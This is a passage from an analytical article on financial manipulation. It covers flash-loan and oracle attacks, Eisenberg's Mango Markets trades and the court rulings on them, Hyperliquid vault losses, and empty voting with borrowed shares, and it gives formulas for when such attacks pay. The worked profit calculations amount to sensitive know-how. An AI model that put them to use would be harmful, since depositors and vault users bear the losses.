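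The loan of 280 million USDC was about 55 times the size of the target pool, and the attacker used most of it to distort other, much deeper pools. A trader with a million dollars or so could have carried out the bZx attacks without a flash loan, but very few people have 280 million USDC available at short notice. A pool's depth protects its price only against people who can't borrow enough to move it. The size of the loan did not determine the gain, though, because the target pool held only about $5.1 million.

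Protos' *Gmak! Flash loan hack hits DeFi platform Makina for $5M* reports that BlockSec, another security company, put the loss at 5.1 million USDC. CertiK valued the 1,299 ETH taken in the transaction at $4.13 million. The Block's *Makina Finance suffers $5 million stablecoin pool exploit* (2026) quotes both kinds of figure as estimates of the loss, but the higher figure is what the victims lost, and the lower is what remained after the loans, trades and fees.

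The person who devised the attack apparently received none of it. According to Rekt, they deployed their attack contract in one block, and in the next a rival worked out what it did, copied it and attacked first. The rival was a searcher, a trader who uses software to find profitable transactions and get ahead of them. The searcher did not need to own 280 million USDC either, so the original attacker's only advantage was knowing how to carry out the attack, and that lasted one block.

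The block's builder, who chose and ordered its transactions, received 1,023 ETH of the proceeds, and a validator, who helps to add blocks to the chain, received the other 276 ETH. Makina offered a 10% bounty for the return of the money. The builder sent back about 920 ETH on those terms, according to AMBCrypto's *Makina recovers majority of funds from exploit* (2026). QuillAudits' *Makina’s $4M Hack* (2026) reports that the validator returned 157.1 ETH and that Makina had recovered more than $3.65 million in total by 26 January. The builder and the validator together kept about 222 ETH, worth roughly $700,000, or 14% of what the pool had lost.

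## Borrowing against collateral whose price the borrower has raised

The second bZx attacker profited by borrowing against overvalued collateral and not repaying the debt. A flash loan funded that attack, but the method also works without one. In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg used about $10 million of his own money to take more than $110 million from the exchange Mango Markets. His collateral was the unrealized profit on a leveraged position.

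### When default pays

A lender with collateral factor *c* lends up to *c* × *p* × *q* against *q* tokens priced at *p*. If the borrower raises the price from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the largest available loan rises from *cp*₀*q* to *cp*₁*q*. The price will fall back afterwards, so a borrower who defaults gives up tokens that cost about *p*₀*q*. If *M* is the loss from raising the price, default pays when

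*cp*₁*q* > *p*₀*q* + *M*

This is the condition from the second bZx attack, written with a collateral factor and with the cost of the collateral on the right. If *M* is small, the price has to rise by a factor of more than 1/*c*. Lowering the collateral factor gives the lender only limited protection, because even at 25% the price has to rise only a little more than fourfold, which is a modest increase for a thinly traded token.

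Suppose a token trades at $1 and a lender accepts it with a collateral factor of two thirds. The lender's oracle copies the price in a constant-product pool that holds 4,000 tokens and $4,000. The agent with $10,000 buys 6,000 tokens at $1 on a larger exchange and spends its other $4,000 in the small pool. That doubles the pool's dollar reserve, so the price there rises to $4, and the agent receives 2,000 tokens. It now deposits all 8,000. At the honest price they would support a loan of $5,333, but at $4 they support

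2/3 × $4 × 8,000 = $21,333

The agent takes the loan and never repays it. It spent $10,000 on tokens worth $8,000 at their honest price, overpaying by $2,000 in the small pool. Before fees, it gains $11,333. With the same purchases, it would have broken even if the lender had valued each token at $1.875.

The loss from raising the price depends on the size of the small pool, not on how much collateral the agent has. An agent with $64,000 could buy 60,000 tokens on the larger exchange and make the same $4,000 purchase in the small pool. It would gain $101,333, about nine times as much from 6.4 times the money. An attacker therefore wants a lot of collateral in a token whose price depends on very little trading. These aims usually conflict, because buying a large share of a thinly traded token pushes up the price the attacker pays.

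People who already hold a lot of the token don't have that problem. If there are so few buyers that selling their tokens would bring in much less than *p*₀*q*, they also give up less by defaulting. For a large enough holder, defaulting can be profitable even at the unmanipulated price. Eisenberg avoided the problem instead by using a futures position that covered nearly every token in circulation.

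### Mango Markets: two accounts and one position

Mango Markets ran on the Solana blockchain and combined an exchange with a lending pool. Users could trade perpetual futures, which are leveraged contracts on an asset's price that never expire. They could also borrow other users' deposits, up to a limit that depended on the value of their own account. That value included unrealised profit, which is the gain on positions still open.

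Two US regulators sued Eisenberg in January 2023: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2023) and the SEC's *Complaint* (2023) describe the trades in detail. Their claims are allegations, but the two complaints agree on most of the numbers.

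Eisenberg opened two anonymous accounts at Mango and put about $5 million in USDC into each. On 11 October 2022, one account sold perpetual futures on 488,302,109 MNGO, Mango's governance token, to the other at $0.0382 per token. The position was worth about $18.7 million, or 3.7 times the deposit in either account. If the price rose, the buying account (the long side) would gain exactly what the selling account (the short side) lost, so the two accounts together had no exposure to the price.

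Only about 500 million MNGO were in circulation, so the position was equivalent to almost 98% of the circulating supply. Eisenberg could not realistically have bought that many tokens, let alone at $0.0382. But a futures contract requires only a counterparty, and the CFTC alleges that he opened the short account to provide one. He could lose at most the $5 million in that account.

### Raising the price of MNGO

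Mango's oracle averaged the price of MNGO on three other exchanges. Eisenberg bought MNGO on all three for about 20 minutes, starting at 6.26 pm New York time. The price rose from about $0.04 to $0.13 on one exchange, $0.45 on another and $0.91 on the third. The simple average of those prices is $0.50, and the CFTC puts the peak price of the futures on Mango at $0.54.

Averaging did not protect Mango much, because one very thin market could raise the average by itself. Even without any rise on the third exchange, the average would have been about $0.21, five times the starting price.

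According to the SEC, Eisenberg's purchases came to just over 4.5 million MNGO, less than 1% of the tokens in circulation. His futures position was more than 100 times as large, so each cent he added to the price raised the value of his purchases by about $45,000 and the paper profit on his long account by $4.9 million.

Neither complaint gives the total cost of the purchases, but a rough upper limit can be calculated from their figures. He paid about $75,000 for just over a million tokens on one exchange. If he had paid the highest price, $0.91, for each of the other 3.5 million, he would have spent about $3.3 million in total. He probably spent much less, since he started buying at around $0.04.

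The SEC's list of orders on one exchange shows how little trading could support a high price. Eisenberg bought 25 MNGO there at $0.455 for about $11, and later another 23,223 at the same price for about $10,600. He paid around $0.05 each for most of the million tokens he bought there.

A flash loan could not have funded these purchases, because Eisenberg spread them over 20 minutes and several exchanges.

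### A loan against profit that nobody could pay

At $0.54, Mango's system showed a profit on the long account of

488.3 million × ($0.54 − $0.0382) = $245 million

The short account owed this money but held only $5 million. That $5 million was gone once the price had risen only 27%, to about $0.048. The other $240 million was a claim on an empty account owned by the same person, yet Mango accepted it as collateral.

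Eisenberg then borrowed and withdrew bitcoin, ether, stablecoins and other tokens in 19 transactions. The CFTC values them at $114 million and the SEC at $116 million. After he stopped buying, MNGO fell to about $0.02, below its price before the attack. The fall erased the paper profit and left Mango's depositors with a debt backed by almost no collateral.

The next day, according to the CFTC, he offered to return about $51 million if Mango agreed not to pursue a criminal investigation or freeze the funds. He would keep about $65 million as a "bug bounty", a reward that protocols pay people who report faults. Members of the council that controlled Mango's software negotiated with him and put revised terms to a vote of MNGO holders on 13 October. Under those terms, Mango would use the returned funds and its own treasury to repay depositors, and MNGO holders would give up any claims.

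The proposal passed with 9.46% of all MNGO in favour and 0.33% against. Two council members who had taken part in the negotiations cast more than half of the votes in favour. Eisenberg sent back about $10 million during the vote and $57 million after it.

### What Eisenberg put in and what he kept

According to the SEC's figures, he kept about $49 million of the $116 million he withdrew, or $39 million after subtracting the $10 million he had deposited. His MNGO purchases reduce this by up to $3.3 million, because he began selling those tokens only after the price had fallen back. His net profit after the settlement was therefore $36–39 million, or roughly three to four times his own capital. If he had returned nothing, it would have been eight to eleven times his capital.

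The victims' loss is harder to determine. According to the SEC, users had about $104 million in total assets on Mango at the time, $12 million less than he withdrew. His own $10 million would explain most of that gap if the SEC left it out of the total. The settlement later reduced depositors' losses, partly at the expense of Mango's treasury.

Eisenberg's attack depended on his own wealth in a way that the bZx attacks did not. At the same leverage and final price, each dollar in the long account produced $49 of paper profit. He also had to match that dollar in the short account, so each dollar he deposited produced about $24.50. The agent with $10,000 could have shown a profit of $245,000 the same way, but only if someone else raised the price. The purchases on a single exchange cost $75,000, more than seven times what the agent owns.

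An attacker would have needed about $4.6 million in the two accounts to borrow the whole $114 million, assuming Mango lent up to the full value of the long account. Eisenberg had about twice that. Mango's leverage and its loans against unrealised profit multiplied his money, but he needed several million dollars to begin with.

### Was it a crime?

On 15 October 2022, Eisenberg wrote publicly that he had been part of a team that ran a "highly profitable trading strategy", and that the trades were legal, "using the protocol as designed". US authorities arrested him in Puerto Rico on 26 December. A jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud in April 2024, but Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions on 23 May 2025, according to *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* (2025) by the blockchain analysis company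 TRM Labs.

The judge vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, but the trial was in New York. His lawyers had argued that none of the charged acts took place in the New York district, according to Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*. The judge did not decide in this part of the ruling whether the trades were illegal manipulation. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) notes that the Justice Department still had to decide whether to retry those two charges.

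The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence didn't show that he had made a false statement to Mango. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* summarises the reasoning. Mango had no terms of service, and the judge found no evidence that it made users promise to repay. Its website used the word "borrow", but in his view it could just as well have said "access collateral". Prosecutors had argued that Eisenberg implied his collateral was valuable when he pressed the borrow button. The judge answered that the platform had measured the collateral's value itself, so Eisenberg had made no false representation.

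The judge based the acquittal on what Mango told its users and asked of them, so a case involving a protocol with written terms and an explicit promise from borrowers to repay might end differently. That reasoning is narrower than the principle that "code is law", which holds that people may do anything a protocol's code allows, though supporters of the principle treated the acquittal as a rare victory in court.

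Prosecutors appealed against the acquittal in a brief filed on 22 December 2025. They argue that borrowing ordinarily implies an intention to repay. Mango's user guide also said borrowers had to pay interest and keep a measure of their account's health above zero until they repaid. The prosecutors argue that fraud doesn't require a written contract, and that the use of an algorithm makes no difference because banks also approve loans by computer. People also controlled Mango's software and shut it down after the attack. The appeal was still undecided when DL News reported on it in 2026.

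The user guide is the prosecutors' best evidence, because it addresses the judge's point that "borrow" was only a label. Their argument about intent also fits the events better. Eisenberg borrowed against a profit that only his own empty account could pay, and he immediately moved the money off the platform. But a plan to default is fraud only if he deceived someone, and the parties dispute whether pressing a button on a website counts as a statement.

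Prosecutors face this difficulty in other markets too. The law firm WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) describes "open-market" manipulation as manipulation through trading alone, without any allegedly fraudulent statement. Prosecutors have often tried to charge it as fraud by arguing that the defendant's conduct implied something false. The firm cites three recent decisions, including the Eisenberg ruling, to show how hard this is.

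The argument from Mango's code also leaves out that Eisenberg raised the price on three other exchanges, whose users were not party to Mango's rules. The CFTC alleges that he opened an account on one of them with a false name and false identification, and that he used another through a connection that made him appear to be in Poland. Those alleged deceptions may matter to a charge of manipulation, but they do not show that he lied to Mango.

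### Cream Finance, YieldBlox and Bonzo Lend

In October 2021, an attack cost the lending protocol Cream Finance about $130 million. The attack relied on a price that came from a contract instead of an exchange. Cream accepted as collateral shares in a vault, a contract that invests its users' deposits. As with Makina's token, the price of a share was the value of the vault's assets divided by the number of shares, so anyone could raise the price by giving the vault money.

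Such a gift normally can't pay for itself. If the vault has issued *N* shares, a gift of *D* dollars raises the price of each by *D*/*N*. A borrower with *q* shares as collateral can then borrow an extra

*cqD*/*N*

Even someone who owned every share (*q* = *N*) could borrow only *c* dollars more for each dollar given away, and *c* is less than one.

The Cream attacker made *q* much larger than *N*. One account deposited vault shares with Cream. A second account, with ETH as collateral, borrowed the shares and passed them to the first, which deposited them again. After another round, Cream was counting the same shares three times. The attacker then borrowed the shares once more and redeemed them, leaving the vault almost empty. Finally, the attacker gave the vault about as much as it still held, which doubled the share price and the stated value of all the shares held as collateral at Cream.

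If a lender counts 100 shares as collateral for every share left in the vault and has a collateral factor of 75%, each dollar given to the vault raises the borrower's limit by $75. Because the price depended only on what was in the vault, the attacker did not have to trade on outside exchanges for 20 minutes as Eisenberg did. The attack fitted into one transaction, so flash loans could fund it.

Lenders were still overvaluing collateral years later. In February 2026 an attacker took about $10 million from the lending protocol YieldBlox by borrowing against collateral at an inflated price. In July 2026 another lending protocol, Bonzo Lend, lost about $9 million after a check on the price of collateral failed.

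Bonzo's attacker needed no leverage and only a few dollars of capital, which they posted as collateral. If the collateral was worth $5, the loan was 1.8 million times its value, so even a collateral factor of 1% would have made no practical difference. In the condition for default, *p*₀*q* was a few dollars, and *M* was close to zero because the attacker could raise the price without trading against anyone.

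The agent with $10,000 would have needed hundreds of times its wealth to take everything from Mango, but it could have taken $9 million from Bonzo and kept nearly all of its $10,000. A limit on its gain based on its wealth would therefore have failed completely at Bonzo.

### Why the loan stops at the pool's deposits

However high the price of the collateral goes, a lending pool cannot hand over tokens it does not hold. If *L* is the value of the tokens available to borrow, the attacker's gain is at most

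min(*cp*₁*q*, *L*) − *p*₀*q* − *M*

If the lending pool in the 8,000-token example holds only $15,000, the agent can borrow $15,000 instead of $21,333, and its gain falls from $11,333 to $5,000. A price of $2.81 would have been enough for that loan, so pushing the price higher costs the agent money without increasing the amount it can borrow.

A borrower can borrow many different tokens against the same inflated collateral. Mango let Eisenberg borrow several kinds of asset against one account, so a single overvalued position allowed him to borrow nearly everything on the platform.

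Eisenberg hit this limit when he borrowed $114 million, which the CFTC describes as all the lending liquidity on the platform. At the peak, his long account appeared to be worth about $250 million, including its original stake. If Mango lent up to an account's full value, he could have borrowed the $114 million at a price of $0.26. The rest of the rise to $0.54 added about $136 million to his paper profit without increasing what he could withdraw.

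This limit does not apply to a lender such as MakerDAO, which creates the tokens it lends. A borrower's potential gain from overvalued collateral there would depend on the issuer's own maximum and on exit liquidity, which is how many of the new tokens the borrower could exchange for other assets before the price collapsed.

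## Leveraged futures positions that pass losses to others

Eisenberg could lose only what he had put into his short account at Mango, however high MNGO rose. Crypto exchanges that offer leverage generally limit a trader's loss to the margin, the money that secures a position, and someone else bears any loss beyond that.

### Who pays when the margin runs out

Suppose a trader posts $1 million of margin and uses 20x leverage to buy 20 million futures contracts at $1 each. The margin covers a 5% fall, to $0.95. The price then jumps down by 15% before the exchange can sell, so it sells at $0.85. The position has lost $3 million, of which the trader pays $1 million. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026), a paper on the risks of futures exchanges, gives a formula for the remainder. If *q* is the number of contracts, *b* the price at which the margin runs out and *e* the price at which the exchange sells,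 the deficit is

*q*(*b* − *e*) = 20 million × ($0.95 − $0.85) = $2 million

Many exchanges pay this loss from an insurance fund first. The fund at dYdX started with $600,000, according to *Systematization of Knowledge* (2022). A fund of that size would leave $1.4 million here for traders who had bet on a fall to pay through auto-deleveraging, in which the exchange forcibly closes winning positions and their holders give up part of their profit. Most exchanges start with the traders whose percentage profit multiplied by leverage is highest, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). Conventional clearing houses also share out a failed member's losses, but *Autodeleveraging* (2025) notes that they generally do so manually and settle disputes through the legal system.

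Hyperliquid, a futures exchange on its own blockchain, has a shared vault called HLP, where users deposit USDC and share the vault's profits and losses. According to Hyperliquid's *Protocol vaults*, the vault makes markets and carries out liquidations. When a trader's equity falls below a minimum called the maintenance margin, the exchange first tries to sell the position on the open market. If equity falls below two thirds of that minimum, the vault takes over the position and any remaining margin, according to Hyperliquid's *Liquidations*.

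For an asset with a maximum leverage of 20x, the maintenance margin is 2.5% of the position. In the example, the vault could therefore take over after a fall of about 3.4%, when about $320,000 of margin remained. If it could not sell until the price was down 15%, the position would lose another $2.32 million. The remaining margin would cover part of that, leaving the vault with a $2 million loss. The vault usually makes money on liquidations because it keeps the leftover margin.

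### Holding both sides

Even with limited liability, the trader in the example loses $1 million. To profit, they need to gain elsewhere from the same price move.

A second account can provide that gain. Suppose the trader also puts $1 million into another account and sells $20 million of the same futures. When the price falls by 15%, the second account gains $3 million and the first loses $1 million. The trader is $2 million ahead, which is exactly what other people have lost. A 15% rise would have the same result. With margin *M* and a position of *N* in each account, a price change of a fraction *r* in either direction yields

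max(0, *N*|*r*| − *M*)

before fees. The accounts have to be separate, since within one account the gain would pay for the loss.

Two safeguards normally prevent a trader from passing losses to others. Liquidation closes the losing position before its margin runs out, unless the price jumps or the position is too large to sell. If liquidation fails, auto-deleveraging takes profit first from the most profitable and most leveraged accounts, which may include the trader's own second account.

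A trader who can move the spot market, where people buy the asset itself, may be able to cause the price jump. They can also withdraw money from the losing account, which makes a liquidation more likely and leaves them with less to lose. Traders on Hyperliquid used both methods in 2025.

### The ETH position, March 2025

On 12 March 2025, Hyperliquid liquidated a trader who had deposited 15.23 million USDC and built a long position of 160,234 ETH, worth about $307 million. The Block's *HYPE drops 8.5% amid $4 million HLP vault loss* (2025) takes these figures from Lookonchain, a blockchain analytics platform. The position was in profit, but selling so much ETH at once would have pushed the price down. The trader instead withdrew money, which left too little margin to support the position, and Hyperliquid's HLP vault had to take it over.

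The trader withdrew 17.09 million USDC in total, for a profit of $1.86 million, or 12% of their own capital. Arkham's *Hyperliquid Whale Passes $4M Loss to HLP Vault* (2025) attributes a $4 million loss at the vault to the cost of closing the position. If the trader had borne that cost, they would have lost about $2.1 million. Hyperliquid also put the vault's loss at about $4 million, but its figure covers all of the vault's trading over 24 hours. Hyperliquid denied that anyone had exploited the protocol. Depositors withdrew more than $130 million from the vault within a day.

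Hyperliquid cut its maximum leverage to 40x for bitcoin and 25x for ETH. Its founder, Jeff Yan, also announced stricter rules on withdrawing margin. Squiffs, in *Hyperliquid Overhauls Margin Mechanism After $4 Million Loss*, quotes him as saying that a profitable manipulation would now have to move the price by almost 20%, which he called "infeasible from a capital perspective". That was reasonable for ETH, but Hyperliquid also listed much smaller tokens.

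### The JELLY short, March 2025

Thirteen days after Yan's statement, someone attacked the vault using JELLY, a memecoin (a token traded mostly for its popularity) with a total market value of about $10 million. One account sold $4.1 million of JELLY futures while two others bought $2.15 million and $1.9 million, according to Arkham's *JELLYJELLY Exploit on Hyperliquid* (2025). Blockworks reported an $8 million short, which is close to the three positions combined.

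The short account then withdrew 2.76 million USDC. Its remaining margin could not support the position, and there were too few sellers for the exchange to close it. The vault took over a short of 398 million JELLY at $0.0113 each. These figures come from *Hyperliquid Attack by the Numbers* (2025), a page on a wiki sympathetic to the exchange. Meanwhile, someone was buying JELLY heavily on spot markets.

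Each rise of one cent now cost the vault about $4 million and earned the attackers' two long accounts about $4.3 million. Estimates of the vault's largest paper loss range from $10 million to the $13.5 million reported by CoinDesk (2025). CoinDesk also gives a market price of $0.50, but the loss at that price would have been about $195 million, so the wiki's figure of $0.05 fits much better.

Auto-deleveraging should have limited the damage, possibly at the expense of the attackers' own long accounts. According to OAK Research's *Hyperliquid and the JELLY attack* (2025), it didn't start because the trigger compared the loss with all the money in HLP, not just the part that handled liquidations. HLP held roughly $290 million, so even a loss larger than JELLY's entire market value before the attack was too small to trigger auto-deleveraging.

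Hyperliquid's validators, who maintain its blockchain, voted unanimously to delist JELLY and settle all positions at $0.0095, about the attackers' opening price. The vault made $700,000, and the attackers' paper profit disappeared. That profit would have been about $12 million at $0.037555, the price the exchange later used for refunds.

Arkham found that the attackers had deposited $7.17 million and withdrawn about $6.26 million, with about $900,000 still in the two long accounts. It estimated that they would lose $4,000 if they could recover the remaining money and nearly $1 million if they could not, according to C# Corner's *Hyperliquid JELLY 'Exploiter' May Lose $1M*. These figures exclude any gain or loss from trading JELLY elsewhere.

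Hyperliquid then limited the liquidation part of its HLP vault to a small share of the vault and tied auto-deleveraging to that part's own losses. Lim reports in *Hyperliquid to Compensate JELLYJELLY Traders and Strengthen Risk Protocols* that it also linked the limit on total positions in a token to the token's market value. That rule should make it much harder to open a $4 million short in a token with a market value of $10 million.

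### Was the forced settlement fair?

AMBCrypto reported that Gracy Chen, chief executive of the rival exchange Bitget, called the settlement "immature, unethical, and unprofessional" and said it set a dangerous precedent. Hyperliquid presented itself as decentralised, but a small group had retroactively overridden the market price. The price they chose also turned the vault's large loss into a profit.

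OAK Research replies that the decision protected users. The Hyper Foundation, which supports the exchange, promised to refund traders with long positions as if they had closed at $0.037555, except for addresses flagged for suspected involvement. OAK Research adds that Hyperliquid had never hidden that it was partly centralised and had described this as a temporary phase. The wiki calls centralised exchanges hypocritical because they also change their rules in ways that hurt customers.

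The refunds largely resolve the complaint about innocent traders, but not the one about discretion. Traders had no published rule for when validators would replace the market price or how they would choose a new one, and the exchange decided which addresses to exclude from the refunds. Hyperliquid's later changes to auto-deleveraging are a better response, because traders can read those rules before they open a position.

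### POPCAT and Fartcoin

In November 2025, a trader caused a loss for Hyperliquid's vault without making any visible profit. The trader withdrew $3 million in USDC from the exchange OKX, spread it over 19 wallets and bought futures on the memecoin POPCAT, according to the analyst MLMabc, cited by ForkLog. The trader also placed about $20 million of buy orders to support the price, and the combined position grew to about $30 million. When the trader cancelled the orders, the price fell and Hyperliquid liquidated the position within seconds.

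The trader lost all $3 million. The Defiant's *Large POPCAT Trades Result in $5 Million Loss for Hyperliquid Vault* reports that the vault was left with more than $25 million of POPCAT exposure and lost $4.9 million. Hyperliquid's team paused vault deposits and withdrawals while it closed the position manually. MLMabc suspected that the trader had deliberately targeted the platform. The trader may have wanted to damage Hyperliquid or held an opposite position elsewhere, but the published figures don't show either.

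In a similar case in April 2026, one entity used four wallets to build long positions of about $15 million in the memecoin Fartcoin, then let Hyperliquid liquidate them, according to CryptoPotato's *Fartcoin Manipulation Attempt Backfires with $3M Liquidation*. This time auto-deleveraging did start and closed some short positions, but the vault still took on a $13 million long position and lost about $1.5 million over 24 hours. The entity lost about $3 million on Hyperliquid, but PeckShield, a blockchain security company, thought it had probably made a large net profit through hedges elsewhere. The article identifies no such positions. CryptoPotato also gives the size of the position as 145 million tokens, which would have been worth about $30 million at the time, so one of its figures must be wrong.

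| Case | Attacker's own capital | Largest position | Attacker's known result | Vault's result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ETH, March 2025 | $15.23 million | $307 million | +$1.86 million | −$4 million |
| JELLY, March 2025 | $7.17 million | $4.1 million on each side | −$4,000 to −$1 million | +$0.7 million |
| POPCAT, November 2025 | $3 million | $30 million | −$3 million | −$4.9 million |
| Fartcoin, April 2026 | at least $3 million | $15 million | −$3 million | −$1.5 million |

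The table covers only Hyperliquid, so it would not show a profitable hedge on another exchange. In these results, only the ETH trader clearly made money, and the vault's losses are a poor guide to what the attackers gained. CoinGecko observes that each incident raised the question of whether HLP's depositors earn enough for the risk they bear.

Some large losses at shared vaults don't come from limited liability. In July 2026, an attacker took $23.75 million from the vault of Ostium, another trading platform, by opening and closing large positions. SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026) reports that the attacker had compromised the system that supplied prices and made false price reports look valid. The vault paid out fictitious profits, and the attacker didn't need to abandon a losing position.

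### How this differs from a flash loan

Unlike a flash lender, a futures exchange requires traders to deposit money before they open a position. The ETH trader on Hyperliquid had to deposit more than $15 million and could have lost much of it if the price had fallen early.

The position also has to stay open long enough for the price to move, which gives other people time to react. Hyperliquid's validators settled the JELLY market more than two hours after the vault took over the short. A flash loan attack takes a single transaction, so nobody can react while it is happening.

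Margin rules can stop an attack even if nobody notices it. Hyperliquid's *Margining* says a trader may withdraw unrealised profit only if the remaining margin is at least 10% of the value of their positions. For some assets, traders can't remove margin from an open position. The 10% rule would have required the ETH trader to keep about $31 million in margin, roughly twice their deposit, for a $307 million position.

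Wealth therefore matters again. If the agent with $10,000 splits its money between two accounts at 20x leverage, one long and one short, each holds a position of $100,000. After a 15% price jump, the long account gains $15,000 and the short account loses its $5,000, so the agent doubles its money, provided that the exchange pays the winning account in full. An agent with $10 million would make $10 million from the same jump.

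This multiple has no fixed limit even at lower leverage, because a thinly traded token can rise much further than 15%. At 3x leverage, each of the agent's accounts would hold a $15,000 position. If the price quadrupled, as JELLY's roughly did, the long account would gain $45,000 and the short account would lose $5,000, for a profit of four times the agent's wealth. But the agent would also have to pay for the purchases that moved the price, or wait for someone else to make them.

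## Voting with borrowed shares in companies

A trader who holds both sides of a futures market needs the price to move. Shareholders can move a company's share price themselves by voting on mergers, buyouts and changes to the share structure. A shareholder who votes for a bad decision normally bears part of the loss, but some investors have avoided this by acquiring votes without the financial risk of the shares.

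Most US public companies give each ordinary share one vote. In *The New Vote Buying* (2006), Hu and Black argue that this gives shareholders an incentive to vote well. They call the opposite case empty voting, and in *Hedge Funds, Insiders, and the Decoupling of Economic and Voting Ownership* (2006) they define an empty voter as someone whose voting rights substantially exceed their net economic ownership. Net economic ownership combines the returns on a person's shares with the returns on any contracts tied to the share price, and can be zero or negative.

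Suppose a proposal would reduce the company's value by *D* but earn the voter *G* on some other investment. A voter whose net economic ownership is a fraction *e* of the company gains

*G* − *eD*

if it passes. When *D* is $1 billion, someone who owns 5% loses $50 million on their shares, so they need to earn more than that elsewhere. An empty voter with *e* = 0 profits from any *G* above zero. If *e* is −2%, the voter earns $20 million from the fall in the share price alone.

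### How a vote comes apart from its share

Before each shareholder meeting, a company sets a record date, and whoever holds the shares on that date may vote. An investor can therefore borrow shares shortly before the record date and return them soon afterwards, a practice Hu and Black call record-date capture. In a stock loan, the borrower owns the shares and gets the votes, but pays any dividends to the lender and later returns the same number of shares. The lender still gains or loses when the price changes.

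In 2002 the hedge fund Laxey Partners owned about 1% of British Land, a UK property company. It borrowed another 8% just before the record date and cast over 9% of the votes in favor of a proposal to break up the company.

Investors can also buy shares and hedge them, for example through an equity swap in which a dealer takes on the gains and losses while the investor keeps the votes. The dealer may in turn hedge by selling the company's shares short. Those sales tend to offset the effect of the investor's purchases on the share price, so the investor can build a large block of votes without raising it.

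Companies have used the same methods to defend themselves. *Equity and Debt Decoupling and Empty Voting II* (Hu and Black, 2008) describes a Hungarian company that bought back 40% of its own shares during a takeover battle. Companies can't vote their own shares, so it lent them to friendly banks that could vote them.

### Borrowing 5% of a company for a day

Buying 5% of a company worth $10 billion costs at least $500 million, and a 10% fall in the share price then costs the buyer $50 million.

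Someone who borrows the 5% instead gives the lender cash collateral, usually 102% of the shares' value, or $510 million here. The lender invests the cash and passes most of the interest back to the borrower. The part it keeps is the borrowing fee, which averaged 0.483% a year in US data for 2007–2009 from Aggarwal, Saffi and Sturgess, in *The Role of Institutional Investors in Voting* (2015). With 250 trading days in a year, one day costs

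$510 million × 0.00483 / 250 = $9,853

The fee is about one fifty-thousandth of the purchase price. Even at 11.14% a year, the highest rate in the data after trimming extreme values, the fee would be about $227,000. The shares are also usually available. On average, investors offered 24% of a company's shares for lending, and borrowers had taken only 4%.

The agent with $10,000 could barely pay the average fee, and it couldn't provide the collateral. Its $10,000 would secure about $9,800 of shares, roughly a millionth of the company. The collateral requirement therefore excludes poor borrowers but puts little of a rich borrower's money at risk, because the lender returns the collateral when the borrower returns the shares. Where votes are tokens, a flash loan can remove the need for collateral, as it did in the attack on the Beanstalk protocol.

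### Perry and Mylan's bid for King

In late 2004 the drug company Mylan Laboratories agreed to buy King Pharmaceuticals by exchanging its own shares for King's. King's share price rose and Mylan's fell, which suggests investors thought Mylan was paying too much. The hedge fund Perry Corp. owned 7 million King shares, so every extra dollar Mylan paid per share was worth $7 million to Perry.

Mylan's shareholders still had to approve the deal. Perry bought 9.9% of Mylan to help it pass and fully hedged those shares, according to Hu and Black. The hedge spared Perry the loss of 9.9 cents that an unhedged owner of the same stake would have borne on every dollar Mylan overpaid. Another hedge fund, Citadel, acquired 4.4% and was rumoured to be doing the same. Mylan abandoned the deal because of accounting problems at King before anyone voted, so it is unclear whether Perry's votes would have decided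 the outcome.

A similar dispute arose in 2006, when the US electronics company M-Flex offered to buy MFS, a company in Singapore. A third company, WBL, controlled both, so M-Flex's charter required a majority of its other shareholders to approve the offer. M-Flex claimed that the hedge fund Stark held at least 48% of those shares, had hedged most or all of its stake, and also owned a large part of MFS. If so, Stark would have profited from M-Flex overpaying for MFS, and it held nearly enough votes to approve the offer alone, even though the vote was supposed to protect M-Flex's minority shareholders. The acquisition failed in 2007 after WBL's shareholders voted against accepting the offer.

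### Henderson Investment

An investor can have even more influence when a small minority can block a proposal. In 2006 Henderson Land offered to buy the 25% of Henderson Investment that it did not own, at a premium. Under Hong Kong law, holders of 10% of those minority shares, or 2.5% of the whole company, could block the buyout. Holders of 2.7% of the company unexpectedly voted against it, which blocked the deal, and the share price fell 17%.

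Hu and Black report that a hedge fund apparently borrowed shares before the record date, voted against the buyout and then sold them short. The fund would have had no economic interest in the shares when it borrowed them and a negative one after it sold them. It knew before other investors that the buyout would fail. One fund apparently held enough votes to block it alone. These details are less certain than the result of the vote.

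The published account doesn't give the fund's profit. If the fund sold short 2.5% of the company just before the price fell 17%, it made about 0.4% of the company's value. Shareholders lost 17%, or 40 times as much. Part of their loss only reversed a rise caused by the offer, but the rest was still much larger than the fund's possible profit. A bond equal to that profit would have covered very little of the loss.

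### Mason Capital and Telus

In February 2012 the Canadian telecoms company Telus proposed converting its non-voting shares into voting shares, one for one. The voting shares had traded at a higher price, and the conversion would eliminate the difference. The US hedge fund Mason Capital set out to defeat the proposal and profit when the price gap returned, according to Davies' *Guide to Shareholder Activism and Proxy Contests in Canada*.

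A trader can bet on the price gap between voting and non-voting shares by buying voting shares and selling the same number of non-voting shares short. If the company's overall value changes, the gains and losses largely cancel out. If the gap widens by $1, the trader earns $1 on each pair. Mason held almost 20% of the votes with a minimal net economic stake, according to Mondaq's *Empty voting a challenge to shareholder democracy*.

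Mason's interests partly aligned with those of other voting shareholders, who would also lose the premium on their shares. But unlike them, Mason had almost no reason to care whether a simpler share structure would make Telus more valuable. Telus later made a revised proposal, and the British Columbia Supreme Court approved the exchange of shares. An agreement between Telus and Mason ended further litigation over the exchange, according to Blakes' *Court Approves Telus Arrangement*.

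### Why votes cost almost nothing

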